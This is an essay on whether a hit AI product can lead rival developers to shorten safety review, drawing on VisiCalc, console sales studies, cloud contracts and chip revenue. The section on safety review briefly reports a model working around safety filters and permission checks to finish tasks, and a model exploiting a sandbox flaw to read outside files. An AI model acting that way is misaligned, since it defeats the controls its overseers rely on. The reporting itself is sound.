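# Killer applications and AI competition: can one successful AI product weaken safety review at rival developers?

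## The claim and the ideas behind it

A killer application is a program so desirable that people adopt the machine or service it runs on in order to use it. The idea comes from the personal computer trade of the 1980s. Applied to artificial intelligence, it raises the question of whether one company's successful product can lead other companies to test their models less. In the argument that it can, a popular assistant wins users for its maker's platform, and rivals fear that those users will not come back, so they rush to release their own models and spend less time checking whether they are dangerous. This argument depends on several claims, some about the economics of platforms and some about how AI companies decide that a model is fit to release.

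### Killer applications and their hosts

The host platform is whatever a program needs to run or reach its users. For a video game, it is a console. For an AI assistant, it may be a phone, an operating system, a cloud service, a type of chip, or the developer's own app and programming interface (the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model). A family that wants to play *Mario Kart World* has to buy a Nintendo Switch 2, because Nintendo makes the game for no other platform. The family buys the console in order to play the game, even though the console costs far more.

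The first recorded use of "killer app" in print is by Jim Seymour in the trade magazine *PC Week* on 24 May 1988, in a passage that Word Spy's *killer app* reprints. He was explaining why large American companies were so slow to take up OS/2, an operating system that IBM and Microsoft had built to succeed DOS. Under the "famous" theory of killer apps, the companies were waiting for two or three programs "written to run only under OS/2" and far better than anything available under DOS. According to the headline, the theory had failed to sway big business, so the earliest citation is sceptical. The condition that the programs run only on OS/2 matters a good deal for AI.

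Seymour called the theory famous, so people in the trade were presumably already using the phrase. According to the entry *killer app* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, they first applied it in the mid-1980s to Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that drove early business demand for the IBM PC, and only later to VisiCalc, an older spreadsheet for the Apple II. *September 08*, a chronicle of computing history, dates another quotation to the *PC Week* of 8 September 1987, which would be eight months before Seymour. But other accounts place that quotation in the May 1988 issue, and Merriam-Webster's *killer app* also gives 1988 as the year of first use.

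Collins defines a killer application as a program that matters enough to "justify purchase of the equipment or software", so popularity alone doesn't qualify. Many people use the phrase more loosely. When lawyers in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft asked Bill Gates about an email in which he had called Internet Explorer a killer application, he answered that it just meant a popular one. Merriam-Webster quotes a line from December 2025 that describes fighting cancer as the killer app. That use may justify AI as a technology, but it gives customers no reason to choose a particular company's platform, and every developer could profit from the demand. The claim about safety needs the strict sense, in which one platform gains users that its rivals wanted.

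### Why users might stay

A program that attracts people to a platform gives the platform's owner a lasting benefit only if those people stay. Economists have several terms for what keeps users on a platform or allows them to leave.

Exclusivity means that a program is available on only one host platform, as *Mario Kart World* is. Nobody picks a streaming service to see a film that every service carries.

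An indirect network effect arises when a platform grows more valuable as more or better complementary products exist for it, and the makers of those products gain as the platform adds users. A bank writes its app for the phones its customers carry, and customers prefer a phone that runs their bank's app. Customers don't care directly how many strangers own the same phone. Economists call the effect direct when users value the other users themselves, as they do on a messaging service.

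A product has a data network effect when data from its use improve it and the better product draws more users. For example, a navigation app that measures traffic from its drivers' phones gives better warnings of jams as more drivers use it. The effect can run out, because the thousandth phone on a stretch of motorway adds almost no information beyond what the first fifty provide.

A switching cost is the money, time, stored data or familiar habits a user gives up by moving to a rival product. Someone with ten years of photographs in one company's storage service may put up with many price rises before moving them. Multi-homing, the use of several competing products or platforms at once, weakens a company's hold on its users. A driver who keeps two ride-hailing apps open takes whichever fare comes first, so neither company can count on keeping that driver.

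This matters for safety because a rival acts on what it expects. If its managers believe that early users will be hard to win back, a month's delay looks damaging, and managers at every other company in the market have the same reason to hurry. The result is a platform race, in which rivals speed up investment and releases because they expect an early lead in users to last. This can happen even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

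### What safety review consists of

Safety review means the tests, outside evaluations, safeguards and sign-off that come before a model is released. Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability, start this review from a safety framework, their published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

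Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards even during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising this framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, deals with risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The risk categories are cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model itself.

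The developer's own staff do most of the testing. Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, and behaviour tests measure what it tends to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes both. To measure capability, specialists in biology and chemistry tried to develop weapons scenarios with the model's help, which is known as red-teaming, and scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert). They generally used a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. To study behaviour, Anthropic ran an automated audit and monitored the model in use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses the monitoring covered, the model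 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task.

Outside evaluators add methods the developer may lack, and they have less of a stake in the launch. What they can find depends on what the developer lets them see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where evaluators send the model requests and read its output; grey-box access, with a limited view of its internal workings; and white-box access, with a full view and the ability to retrain it. Anthropic uses outside testers' findings to assess risk and decide whether to launch. One tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and disclosed it.

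Safeguards are measures that make a capable model harder to misuse. Some are part of the model's training, and others are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers. A developer can also limit who gets access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model in two versions. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

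The company then has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the company must record why and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A company can also limit who gets a model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

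A developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic publishes one with each release, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. For most outsiders, the card is the main record of what the review involved, and it is written by the company that wants to sell the model. Public criticism tends to come after release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the card for Anthropic's November model, appeared two days after the model came out.

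### What takes time and what can overlap

Much of this work can run in parallel. Automated tests depend more on computing power than on time, and the biology team does not have to wait for the cybersecurity team. Testing can also begin before training ends, and Anthropic evaluates several saved versions of a model during training. Safeguards can sometimes be reused, as when Fable 5.1 was released with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safety work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, so that part of it comes before release and part continues afterwards.

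Other steps take calendar time whatever the budget. The final judgement of risk has to wait for the version the company intends to ship. If a test exposes a fault, engineers must fix it before anyone can test the fix. Human experts need days with the model, and outside evaluators need longer because they often have to build a test before running it. The testing window is the number of days evaluators have access to a model before its release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses, using tools they already have. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. This comparison assumes a constant number of staff, so that more days mean more expert hours.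 A larger team could make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because people can't easily split up the work of learning how an unfamiliar model behaves.

Testing early also has a drawback, because the more a model changes afterward, the less the results apply to the product customers get. Anthropic's expert red-teamers mostly worked on an earlier snapshot, which the company considered representative. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even within 20 business days.

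When review tasks run at the same time, the longest one determines how soon they are all finished. Suppose automated tests take 3 days, expert red-teaming 10 and outside evaluation 20, all starting together, and the decision takes 2 more days. The review lasts 22 days. Cutting the automated tests to one day would not shorten the review, but halving the outside evaluation would reduce it to 12 days. A developer in a hurry therefore has most to gain by trimming the slow work, which is often done by people outside the company.

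### The claim as four links

The argument from a hit product to weaker testing has four links, and each can fail alone.

1. A hit product raises demand for its host platform. This fails if people can use the product, or another just as good, on whatever host they already have.
2. Rivals expect the lead to last, and they answer it. Google's response to the launch of ChatGPT is the usual example. But rivals may judge that users will drift back or keep several assistants, or they may leave the leader its market and look for a different one.
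3. The rivals' release cycles shorten. A company can also answer with lower prices, more advertising or a deal with a phone maker, and bring out its models no sooner than before.
4. The rivals' safety review shrinks. A company that releases more often may hire more testers or run more of the work in parallel, and then the review gets quicker without getting thinner.

A release cycle is the time between one developer's successive major model releases. It is easy to confuse with the pooled release gap, which is the time between successive releases by any developer in a group. If four developers each release a major model every 120 days, evenly spaced, a new one appears every 30 days. If two more developers join on the same schedule, with releases still evenly spaced, the gap falls to 20 days even though no developer has sped up, so only a change in the individual cycles would support the claim.

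A safety review that "shrinks" may take fewer days, include fewer tests, give outsiders less access or end with the developer accepting more risk, and any one of these can change without the others. Some reductions are defensible. Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies for a model that does not advance the frontier, reasoning that they would be unlikely to change the result. A developer that moves to smaller, more frequent releases could end up doing less testing per model for that reason alone.

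The claim requires all four links to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the previous ones held, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance. Safety review could also weaken for other reasons. A company may cut testing because it is short of money, or rush to match an impressive product that did not drive sales of any platform. So if the first link failed, the comparison with killer applications would fail too, but competition could still erode safety review.

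## How one program sells the machine it runs on

The first step in the argument is that a hit product raises demand for the machine it runs on. Researchers have studied this effect mainly in personal computers around 1980 and in video games since the 1990s. It occurs in both, but is usually smaller and shorter than the famous cases suggest.

### From program to machine

Most people buy a computer for what they can do with it, so they compare the combined price of the machine and its programs with what the two together are worth to them. In 1979 the VisiCalc spreadsheet cost about $100, and the Apple II computer it ran on cost $2,000 or more. Suppose a small accounting firm values an Apple II at $1,200 without a spreadsheet and $3,000 with one. The firm would lose $800 by buying the computer alone for $2,000, but it gains $900 by buying both for $2,100, so it buys the computer only because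 VisiCalc is available.

This works for Apple only while rival computers lack the program. If VisiCalc, or a spreadsheet just as good, also runs on an equally good $1,500 computer from a rival, the firm buys that one and comes out $1,400 ahead. The spreadsheet still leads the firm to buy a computer, but Apple earns nothing from the sale.

Some people who buy a program already own the machine it runs on or would have bought the machine anyway. The program's sales are therefore a rough upper limit on the number of machines bought because of it.

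The last step is the indirect network effect, which could turn a burst of sales into a lead that outlasts the program that started it.

### VisiCalc and the Apple II

Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, had the idea for VisiCalc, and his friend Bob Frankston wrote the code. The program showed a grid of numbers and formulas, and when a user changed one number, it recalculated every figure that depended on it. *VisiCorp 1978-1984 (Revised)*, a business-school case study (Rumelt, 2003), compares VisiCalc with financial modelling languages that cost $20,000 or more and that users had to learn first.

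Bricklin had planned to write VisiCalc for a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer. Dan Fylstra, whose company Personal Software published the program, talked him into using the Apple II instead. In *The Creation and Destruction of VisiCalc*, Fylstra (2004) recalls that Apple's design and marketing had impressed him, and that he lent Bricklin an Apple II.

The first copy of VisiCalc shipped on 17 October 1979, and for about a year it ran only on the Apple II. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said that no other early home computer had enough memory for it. According to Rumelt, computer owners took to the program at once, and dealers then saw more and more customers buying an Apple just to run it. Some of those customers worked at Tandy, which made the rival TRS-80 computer. In *VisiCalc 1979*, Fylstra's business partner, Jennings, describes a visit there, when a few managers had Apples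 on their desks for budgeting.

Estimates of how many Apple IIs VisiCalc sold are weak. The abstract of Haigh (2004), *Oral History of Dan Fylstra*, gives "tens of thousands" with no source. The more precise claim that VisiCalc accounted for over a quarter of the Apple IIs sold in 1979 is hard to reconcile with the publisher's own sales. Jennings lists 1,293 copies for October, 1,077 for November and 1,888 for December, or 4,258 in all. Even if every copy had led to the sale of an Apple II, that would be a quarter of the year's sales only if Apple sold no more than about 17,000 machines in 1979. The publisher's revenue and sales figures are also hard to reconcile. Rumelt attributes almost all of the company's 1979 revenue of $882,000 to VisiCalc, but 4,258 copies at the list price of $99.50 would have brought in at most $424,000.

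By the spring of 1981, VisiCalc had sold 100,000 copies in total. That is a loose upper limit on the number of Apple computers it helped sell in the first eighteen months, because by then it also ran on other companies' computers and some of its buyers had owned an Apple for years. "Tens of thousands" is a reasonable guess for that period. Later totals are even less useful. *How a software winner went sour*, a 1984 article reprinted on a retrocomputing forum, gives more than 700,000 copies, but by then the IBM PC version had earned more than any other.

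Wozniak said that VisiCalc and the floppy disk drive together made Apple number one. But by most measures Apple did not overtake Tandy in units sold until 1982 or 1983, according to *Was the TRS-80 once the top-selling computer?*, a history page about Tandy's machine. There is better evidence that Apple's buyers changed. Apple had expected to sell mainly to hobbyists at home, but Wozniak recalled a perception after VisiCalc that 90 per cent of Apple IIs were going to small businesses.

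Fylstra told Haigh that VisiCalc and the Apple II needed each other equally. He also credited computer shops, especially the ComputerLand chain, whose staff could demonstrate the two together. His company had signed up 500 or 600 dealers before the program came out. Even a better program might have sold very few computers without dealers.

### What rivals did, and how long they took

Makers of competing computers mostly tried to get VisiCalc onto their own machines. Fylstra describes "tremendous demand" from them, which he wanted to meet because every new version widened his market. The program's developers also gained from each new version, but Apple benefited from keeping VisiCalc to itself. The Commodore PET and the Atari 800 were the first of these competing machines to get it because they used the same processor as the Apple II.

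Slower conversions left room for imitators. Computers with the CP/M operating system used a different processor and usually a separate terminal as a display, so VisiCalc would have needed a rewrite to run on them. Adam Osborne wanted a spreadsheet for his new portable computer, and when Bricklin and Frankston's firm, Software Arts, couldn't promise one in time, he went to Sorcim. Its SuperCalc became the main spreadsheet for CP/M machines. Fylstra told Haigh that he had heard of imitations within six months of VisiCalc's launch, but that none had its polish or distribution. Rivals took much longer to win VisiCalc's customers than to copy the idea.

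The IBM PC followed in August 1981, 22 months after VisiCalc. IBM had let Personal Software work in secret on a version for the unannounced machine, and VisiCalc was on sale the day the PC launched. The IBM managers Jennings dealt with already knew the program well, and he concluded they must have had some Apples in the office too. The PC version ended whatever remained of Apple's exclusive hold on VisiCalc among business customers.

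The IBM version of VisiCalc had essentially the same features as the Apple one and used only 64 of the PC's 256 kilobytes of memory. Mitch Kapor, a former VisiCalc product manager, saw an opportunity. He founded Lotus Development with the $1.2 million that Personal Software had paid him for two other programs, and designed a spreadsheet for the IBM PC. Kapor says in *Lessons From the Rise and Quick Decline of the First ‘Killer App’* (Mims, 2019) that most people thought this was very risky because the Apple II was the dominant machine.

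Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983, 39 months after VisiCalc and 17 months after the IBM PC. It was fast and could draw charts. It also opened VisiCalc files and accepted most of VisiCalc's keystroke commands, so users lost little by switching. VisiCalc's sales fell from more than 39,000 copies in January 1983 to 5,700 in December.

1-2-3 was the second killer application to draw business customers to a new machine, but IBM couldn't keep those customers to itself either. Other companies built compatible computers and advertised that they ran 1-2-3. A few years later, users moved to Microsoft's Windows. Mims attributes much of that move to people who wanted the best system for Excel, Microsoft's own spreadsheet, while Lotus was busy with a version of 1-2-3 for OS/2.

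### How many consoles a hit game sells

The spreadsheet story is a single line of cases, and many of the people who tell it took part in it. Video games allow a better test, because each console gets several hits at different times. Binken and Stremersch (2009), in *The effect of superstar software on hardware sales in system markets*, studied 11 home consoles in the United States from 1993 to 2004. They counted a game as a superstar if it had a quality rating of 90 or above, as 89 of the roughly 5,800 available games did. Choosing hits by rating rather than sales avoids a circular result, since almost any game sells better on a console that is itself selling well.

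They then used a panel model, a statistical method that follows several consoles over the same period and uses both the differences between them and the changes in each. With it, they estimated how much a console's sales rose in the months after a superstar game appeared, separately from the effect of the number of games already available.

On average, a superstar game raised a console's sales by 14 per cent, or 167,000 units, over five months, after which the effect disappeared. These figures imply that the console would have sold about 1.2 million units in those months without the game. The game sold about 835,000 copies, or five for every extra console, so Binken and Stremersch conclude that one buyer in five also bought the console needed to play it. That conclusion rests on sales totals, and nobody asked the customers why they bought. Publishers may also time their best games for months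 when consoles sell well anyway, and a statistical model can only partly separate the game's effect from that of the timing.

At the same ratio, VisiCalc's first 100,000 copies would have led to the sale of 20,000 computers. The true share may well have been higher, because few people owned a personal computer in 1979 and a business had more to gain from a spreadsheet than a player does from another good game.

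A console gained about as much from a superstar that was also available on competing consoles as from an exclusive one. But when the superstar was exclusive, competing consoles did not get that increase. Suppose two consoles would each sell 1.2 million units over five months. A superstar that appears on both adds 167,000 to each, so their sales stay equal. If it appears on only one, that console sells about 1.37 million and takes 53 per cent of their combined sales instead of half.

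A gain of three percentage points for five months is useful, but far smaller than control of a market. Binken and Stremersch reserve the term "killer application" for a title that lets one system dominate another, and their average effect doesn't show that any game did this. An average can hide a few much larger successes, however, and they mention that *Super Mario 64* may have had an outsized effect on Nintendo 64 sales.

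### Whether software has to come first

If people will buy a machine to run one program, the machine doesn't need a large software library before it succeeds. Many economists and business writers had assumed it did. Stremersch, Tellis and colleagues (2007) tested this assumption in *Indirect Network Effects in New Product Growth*, using yearly figures for nine markets from each product's launch. They counted anything the equipment plays or displays as "software", including television programmes and websites. For each market, they found the year of takeoff, when growth sped up most relative to the level already reached.

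| What took off first | Markets |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Black-and-white television, compact disc, Laserdisc, the World Wide Web, i-Mode (a Japanese mobile internet service) |
| Both in the same year | Colour television, DVD, Nintendo's Game Boy |
| Software | CD-ROM |

U.S. sales of television sets took off when only seven stations were on the air. Because a takeoff date can be wrong by several years, Stremersch and colleagues also tested whether past figures for hardware helped predict those for software, and vice versa. In five markets, the number of machines in use predicted how much software was available later. The amount of software predicted later hardware sales only in the compact disc market.

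This doesn't necessarily contradict the VisiCalc story, because the tests counted titles and ignored their quality. A growing catalogue of games did not increase Game Boy sales. Stremersch and colleagues credit the machine's growth to a single game, *Tetris*, which was released at the same time and often came in the same box. They suggest that DVD buyers, too, may have cared only about the top films. Besides killer applications, their explanations for hardware that sells before it has much software are the prestige of owning something new and, on the web, users who create their own content. All nine technologies in the study survived, so it can't show how often a machine failed for lack of programs.

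Even where a larger choice of software does help sales, price and features can matter more. *Empirical Analysis of Indirect Network Effects in the Market for Personal Digital Assistants* (Nair, Chintagunta and Dubé, 2004) compares handheld organisers that ran Palm's operating system with those that ran Microsoft's. By July 2002, the software network effect explained about 22 per cent of the difference in sales, measured on a logarithmic scale, and price and model features explained the rest.

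A hit can also hurt the other software makers who are supposed to benefit from its success. *Halo or Cannibalization?* (Allen, Gretz and colleagues, 2021) separated two effects in video game data from 1995 to 2019. A new game takes sales from older games on the same console, but it may also attract new console owners who then buy older games. Superstar games attracted significantly more owners, but they generally also took more sales from older games. The overall effect on older games was positive only when the new game was both a superstar and part of a franchise, and was neutral or negative for every other kind of new game.

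A superstar game can easily take as many sales from older games as it brings them. Of the 835,000 people who buy an average superstar, about 167,000 buy the console because of it and 668,000 do not. If one in four of those 668,000 buys it instead of an older game, older games lose 167,000 sales. The 167,000 new console owners would then each have to buy one older game to make up the loss. A hit can therefore bring the platform owner customers without giving other developers a reason to write more for the platform, in which case the indirect network effect does not start.

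### When the advantage lasts

To stay ahead, a platform has to keep its hit exclusive. A publisher that keeps a game off a second console gives up sales there, so the platform owner has to compensate it. On the averages above, the publisher gives up about 835,000 copies, while the rival sells 167,000 fewer consoles. If the publisher earns $20 a copy, the compensation comes to $16.7 million, or $100 for every console the rival fails to sell. A company that makes both the program and the machine, as Nintendo does with its *Mario* games, can impose exclusivity without negotiating, though it still gives up the sales. Apple had no such control over VisiCalc, which was exclusive to the Apple II for only about a year.

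The host also has to cost enough that people settle for one. A firm that had spent $2,000 on an Apple II had good reason to keep using it. When a second host is cheap or free, multi-homing is easy, and winning a customer doesn't take that customer away from a rival. But a high price also limits how many people will buy the host for one program, so the program has to be good enough to justify the price.

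Imitation also has to be slow. VisiCalc had copies within months, but more than three years passed before one replaced it. Until then, its dealers and reputation made up for missing features. The companies behind VisiCalc could have used that time to improve it, but they added little. Fylstra blames Software Arts, though he is hardly neutral, since his company and Software Arts sued each other. Once Lotus had a better program that could read VisiCalc's files, VisiCalc lost its three-year lead within a year.

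Finally, the platform needs more hits. A superstar game stops bringing in new customers after five months, though those it has brought in may keep their consoles for years. Binken and Stremersch therefore advise console makers to maintain a steady flow of superstars. The 89 in their study average about eight per console, enough to raise a console's sales for about 40 months if they arrive five months apart. Apple couldn't count on independent authors for a steady flow of hits. A man who had worked on VisiCalc wrote the next great spreadsheet, but he wrote it for IBM's machine.

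## Which platforms an AI assistant sells when one model runs on many

VisiCalc sold Apple II computers because, for about a year, it ran on nothing else. An AI assistant depends on several products at once, so it is harder to say which of them it helps sell. Its model runs on chips, usually in a cloud company's data centre, and people reach it from a phone or laptop through the developer's app or programming interface. If the assistant brings customers to only one device, cloud or chip, companies selling competing products have a reason to respond.

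### The user's device

The phone or laptop looks most like the Apple II, since it is the machine a person buys. But the model runs in a data centre, so an old phone with a browser can use the same version of ChatGPT or Claude as a new one. Neither assistant is exclusive to one phone maker, so customers have little reason to buy a particular phone to get one.

Sales at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, give a rough idea of the split between data centres and devices. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its edge computing business, which sells chips for machines outside data centres, took in $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its data centre business took in 13 times as much. The $8.2 billion overstates what assistants added to device sales, because people also buy these chips to play games, but it leaves out most phones,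 which use other companies' chips.

### The cloud

A cloud company earns money from an assistant by renting computers to the developer and by reselling the model to businesses. Amazon resells models through Bedrock, which offers its cloud customers models from several developers.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. When it amended its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November 2026, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of which was for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects to incur about half of that before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

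Anthropic has spread these contracts over several hosts. Even if it leaves the capacity unused, it owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX.

OpenAI has no public filing, so estimates of its commitments come from its suppliers' filings and from company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a small newsletter's tally, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a similar estimate from September of $750 billion. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic, less than the total in Anthropic's own filing, mainly because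 the newsletter leaves out data centre leases. It counts contracts at face value, including upper limits that the buyers may never reach. No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel the contracts that make up $688 billion of its total.

These sums are a poor measure of the demand that a hit product created, because they cover capacity that the developers expect to need years from now, and much of it will not serve customers. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Less than a third of that went on answering Claude's users, and most of the rest went on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A cloud company therefore earns a good deal from a developer still working on its next hit, whereas Apple earned nothing from a programmer until somebody bought an Apple II.

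Resale is closer to the VisiCalc case, because the customer pays the host to use the program. Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's filing in September, and 龙 relayed its figures in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In 2025 about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales, or 47 per cent of its revenue, went through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11 per cent in 2023. By Reuters' calculation, the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. That comes to roughly $350 million in total, which is small compared with the rental contracts.

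### The chips

Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110 per cent in a year. If AI has raised any company's sales the way a killer application raised those of the Apple II, that company is Nvidia. However, Anthropic's entire computing bill for the nearest calendar quarter was $9.9 billion, about 9 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and part of it paid for other companies' chips. The comparison is loose, because a cloud company buys a chip once and then rents it out for years, but it still makes it hard to attribute Nvidia's growth to one product.

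The leading assistants also run on chips from Nvidia's competitors. Claude runs on Nvidia's and AMD's processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic spent years and a lot of money writing software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. OpenAI also buys from more than one chip maker. In November it contracted for 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). A small developer that can't afford to adapt its models to several chips may depend much more on one supplier.

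Nvidia sells to competing cloud providers. It is shipping its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, to Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two smaller providers. Users who leave ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini are still likely to bring Nvidia some business.

### The developer's own app and interface

The developer's own app comes closest to an exclusive host. Only OpenAI offers ChatGPT, with its saved conversations and settings, but the model inside it is also available elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a 2026 model, lists four ways to reach the model: ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon's Bedrock. A bank that already buys its computing from Amazon can use Astra without ChatGPT.

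Anthropic's revenue, a rough measure of demand, reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the figure of a year earlier. In 2025, 47 per cent of its sales went through two clouds, so at most 53 per cent came through its own app and interface.

As with Nintendo and *Mario*, one company makes both the program and the platform it runs on, so it doesn't have to pay anyone for exclusivity. But a Nintendo customer buys a console first, while someone trying a new assistant may only have to open an account and can keep using their old assistant.

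### Selling one model through every cloud

For some years, OpenAI sold its models through a single cloud. When Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, they announced that OpenAI's programming interface would remain exclusive to Azure. Astra's availability on Bedrock shows that this exclusivity has ended. Anthropic had already expanded to more clouds. In an announcement that its investor GIC republished, it called Claude the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

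When every cloud sells the same model, a cloud can gain from it without taking customers from its competitors, much as two consoles gain equally from a superstar game that both carry. Suppose a company spends $1 million on Claude through Amazon. At the average rate for 2025, Amazon keeps about $160,000 and Anthropic gets $840,000, some of which it pays to cloud providers for computing. If the company had preferred Astra, it would still have had no reason to leave Amazon, and Amazon has little reason to rush out its own model to keep such customers.

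Selling models through many clouds takes some pressure off the hosts but may put more on the companies that train them. A business that buys both Claude and Astra from the same cloud can move its work from Claude to Astra without finding a new supplier, and it may be able to keep its existing security arrangements. That makes each developer's customers easier for the others to reach.

A cloud company can also compete without releasing anything. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. They can also see its prices and decide how hard their sales staff promote Claude.

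### Renting a leading model

A host that lacks a leading model can pay for someone else's. The best-known case is Apple, whose own models had fallen behind. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini, including the models behind a new version of its assistant, Siri. Two months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year.

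Renting a model costs Apple much less than developing a frontier model would. Anthropic spent more than two thirds of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 on things other than serving customers. That was at least $5.9 billion, or about $12 billion a year. Apple's rent is about a twelfth of that annual figure, which doesn't include researchers' salaries. The price that Bloomberg reported may have changed since, and Apple can bargain harder than most because Google wants to be on the iPhone. A smaller phone maker might pay more for each user or get a weaker model.

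Microsoft had less need to rent a model, since it already had rights to OpenAI's models. Even so, in September 2025 it began to offer Claude inside Copilot, its assistant for office work. At first those requests went to Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft was sending its customers' work to its biggest competitor in cloud computing. In November, Anthropic agreed to buy computing capacity from Microsoft. Google and Amazon also use Claude, according to Forlini, although both train competing models.

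Being able to rent a model matters for the claim about safety because it gives a company that has fallen behind an alternative to rushing its own. A console company can't get *Mario* from Nintendo, but if Apple sees a rival phone maker gain from a better assistant, it can sign a contract for one. That is much quicker than training a model and gives Apple no reason to cut tests short. The renter does become dependent on its supplier, and Apple's supplier also makes Android, the main competitor to iOS. That may be why renting often doesn't replace development. Microsoft set up a team to build its own frontier models in November 2025, when it was already renting Claude. A company that rents while it develops is at least under less pressure to release its own model before it is ready.

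### Copying a leading model

Companies can also imitate a successful model. Some developers make this easier by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can modify the model or run it on any suitable host. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also makes imitation easier. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this openly in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, to improve smaller models that other companies had published.

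Rivals can do the same without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved as a result.

Analysts usually measure in months how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They take the best score any open-weight model has reached on a test and look up when a closed model first reached it. If a closed model first scored 60 in March and an open-weight one matches it in August, the lag is five months. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, applied this method in mid-2026 to the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

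Dborin was right not to take that date seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. The average is therefore a better guide than the main index alone, though it hides wide differences between tests. All these figures leave out any stronger models that developers had not released.

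A short lag makes a lead less valuable, but it can still give a developer a reason to hurry. The strength of that reason depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 March, and rivals working independently will match it on 1 June. If the developer spends an extra month on testing, its lead falls from three months to two. If rivals can match the model only by distilling it, which takes three months, they can't start until it is on sale. The lead then lasts three months whenever the developer releases, so the extra testing delays revenue by a month but doesn't shorten the lead. Real competitors do some of both, and shared research findings complicate the matter further.

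A rival can also match a model's test scores without taking its customers. VisiCalc had imitators within six months, about as fast as open-weight models follow closed ones today, but it kept most of its market for more than three years.

### Building a platform inside the assistant

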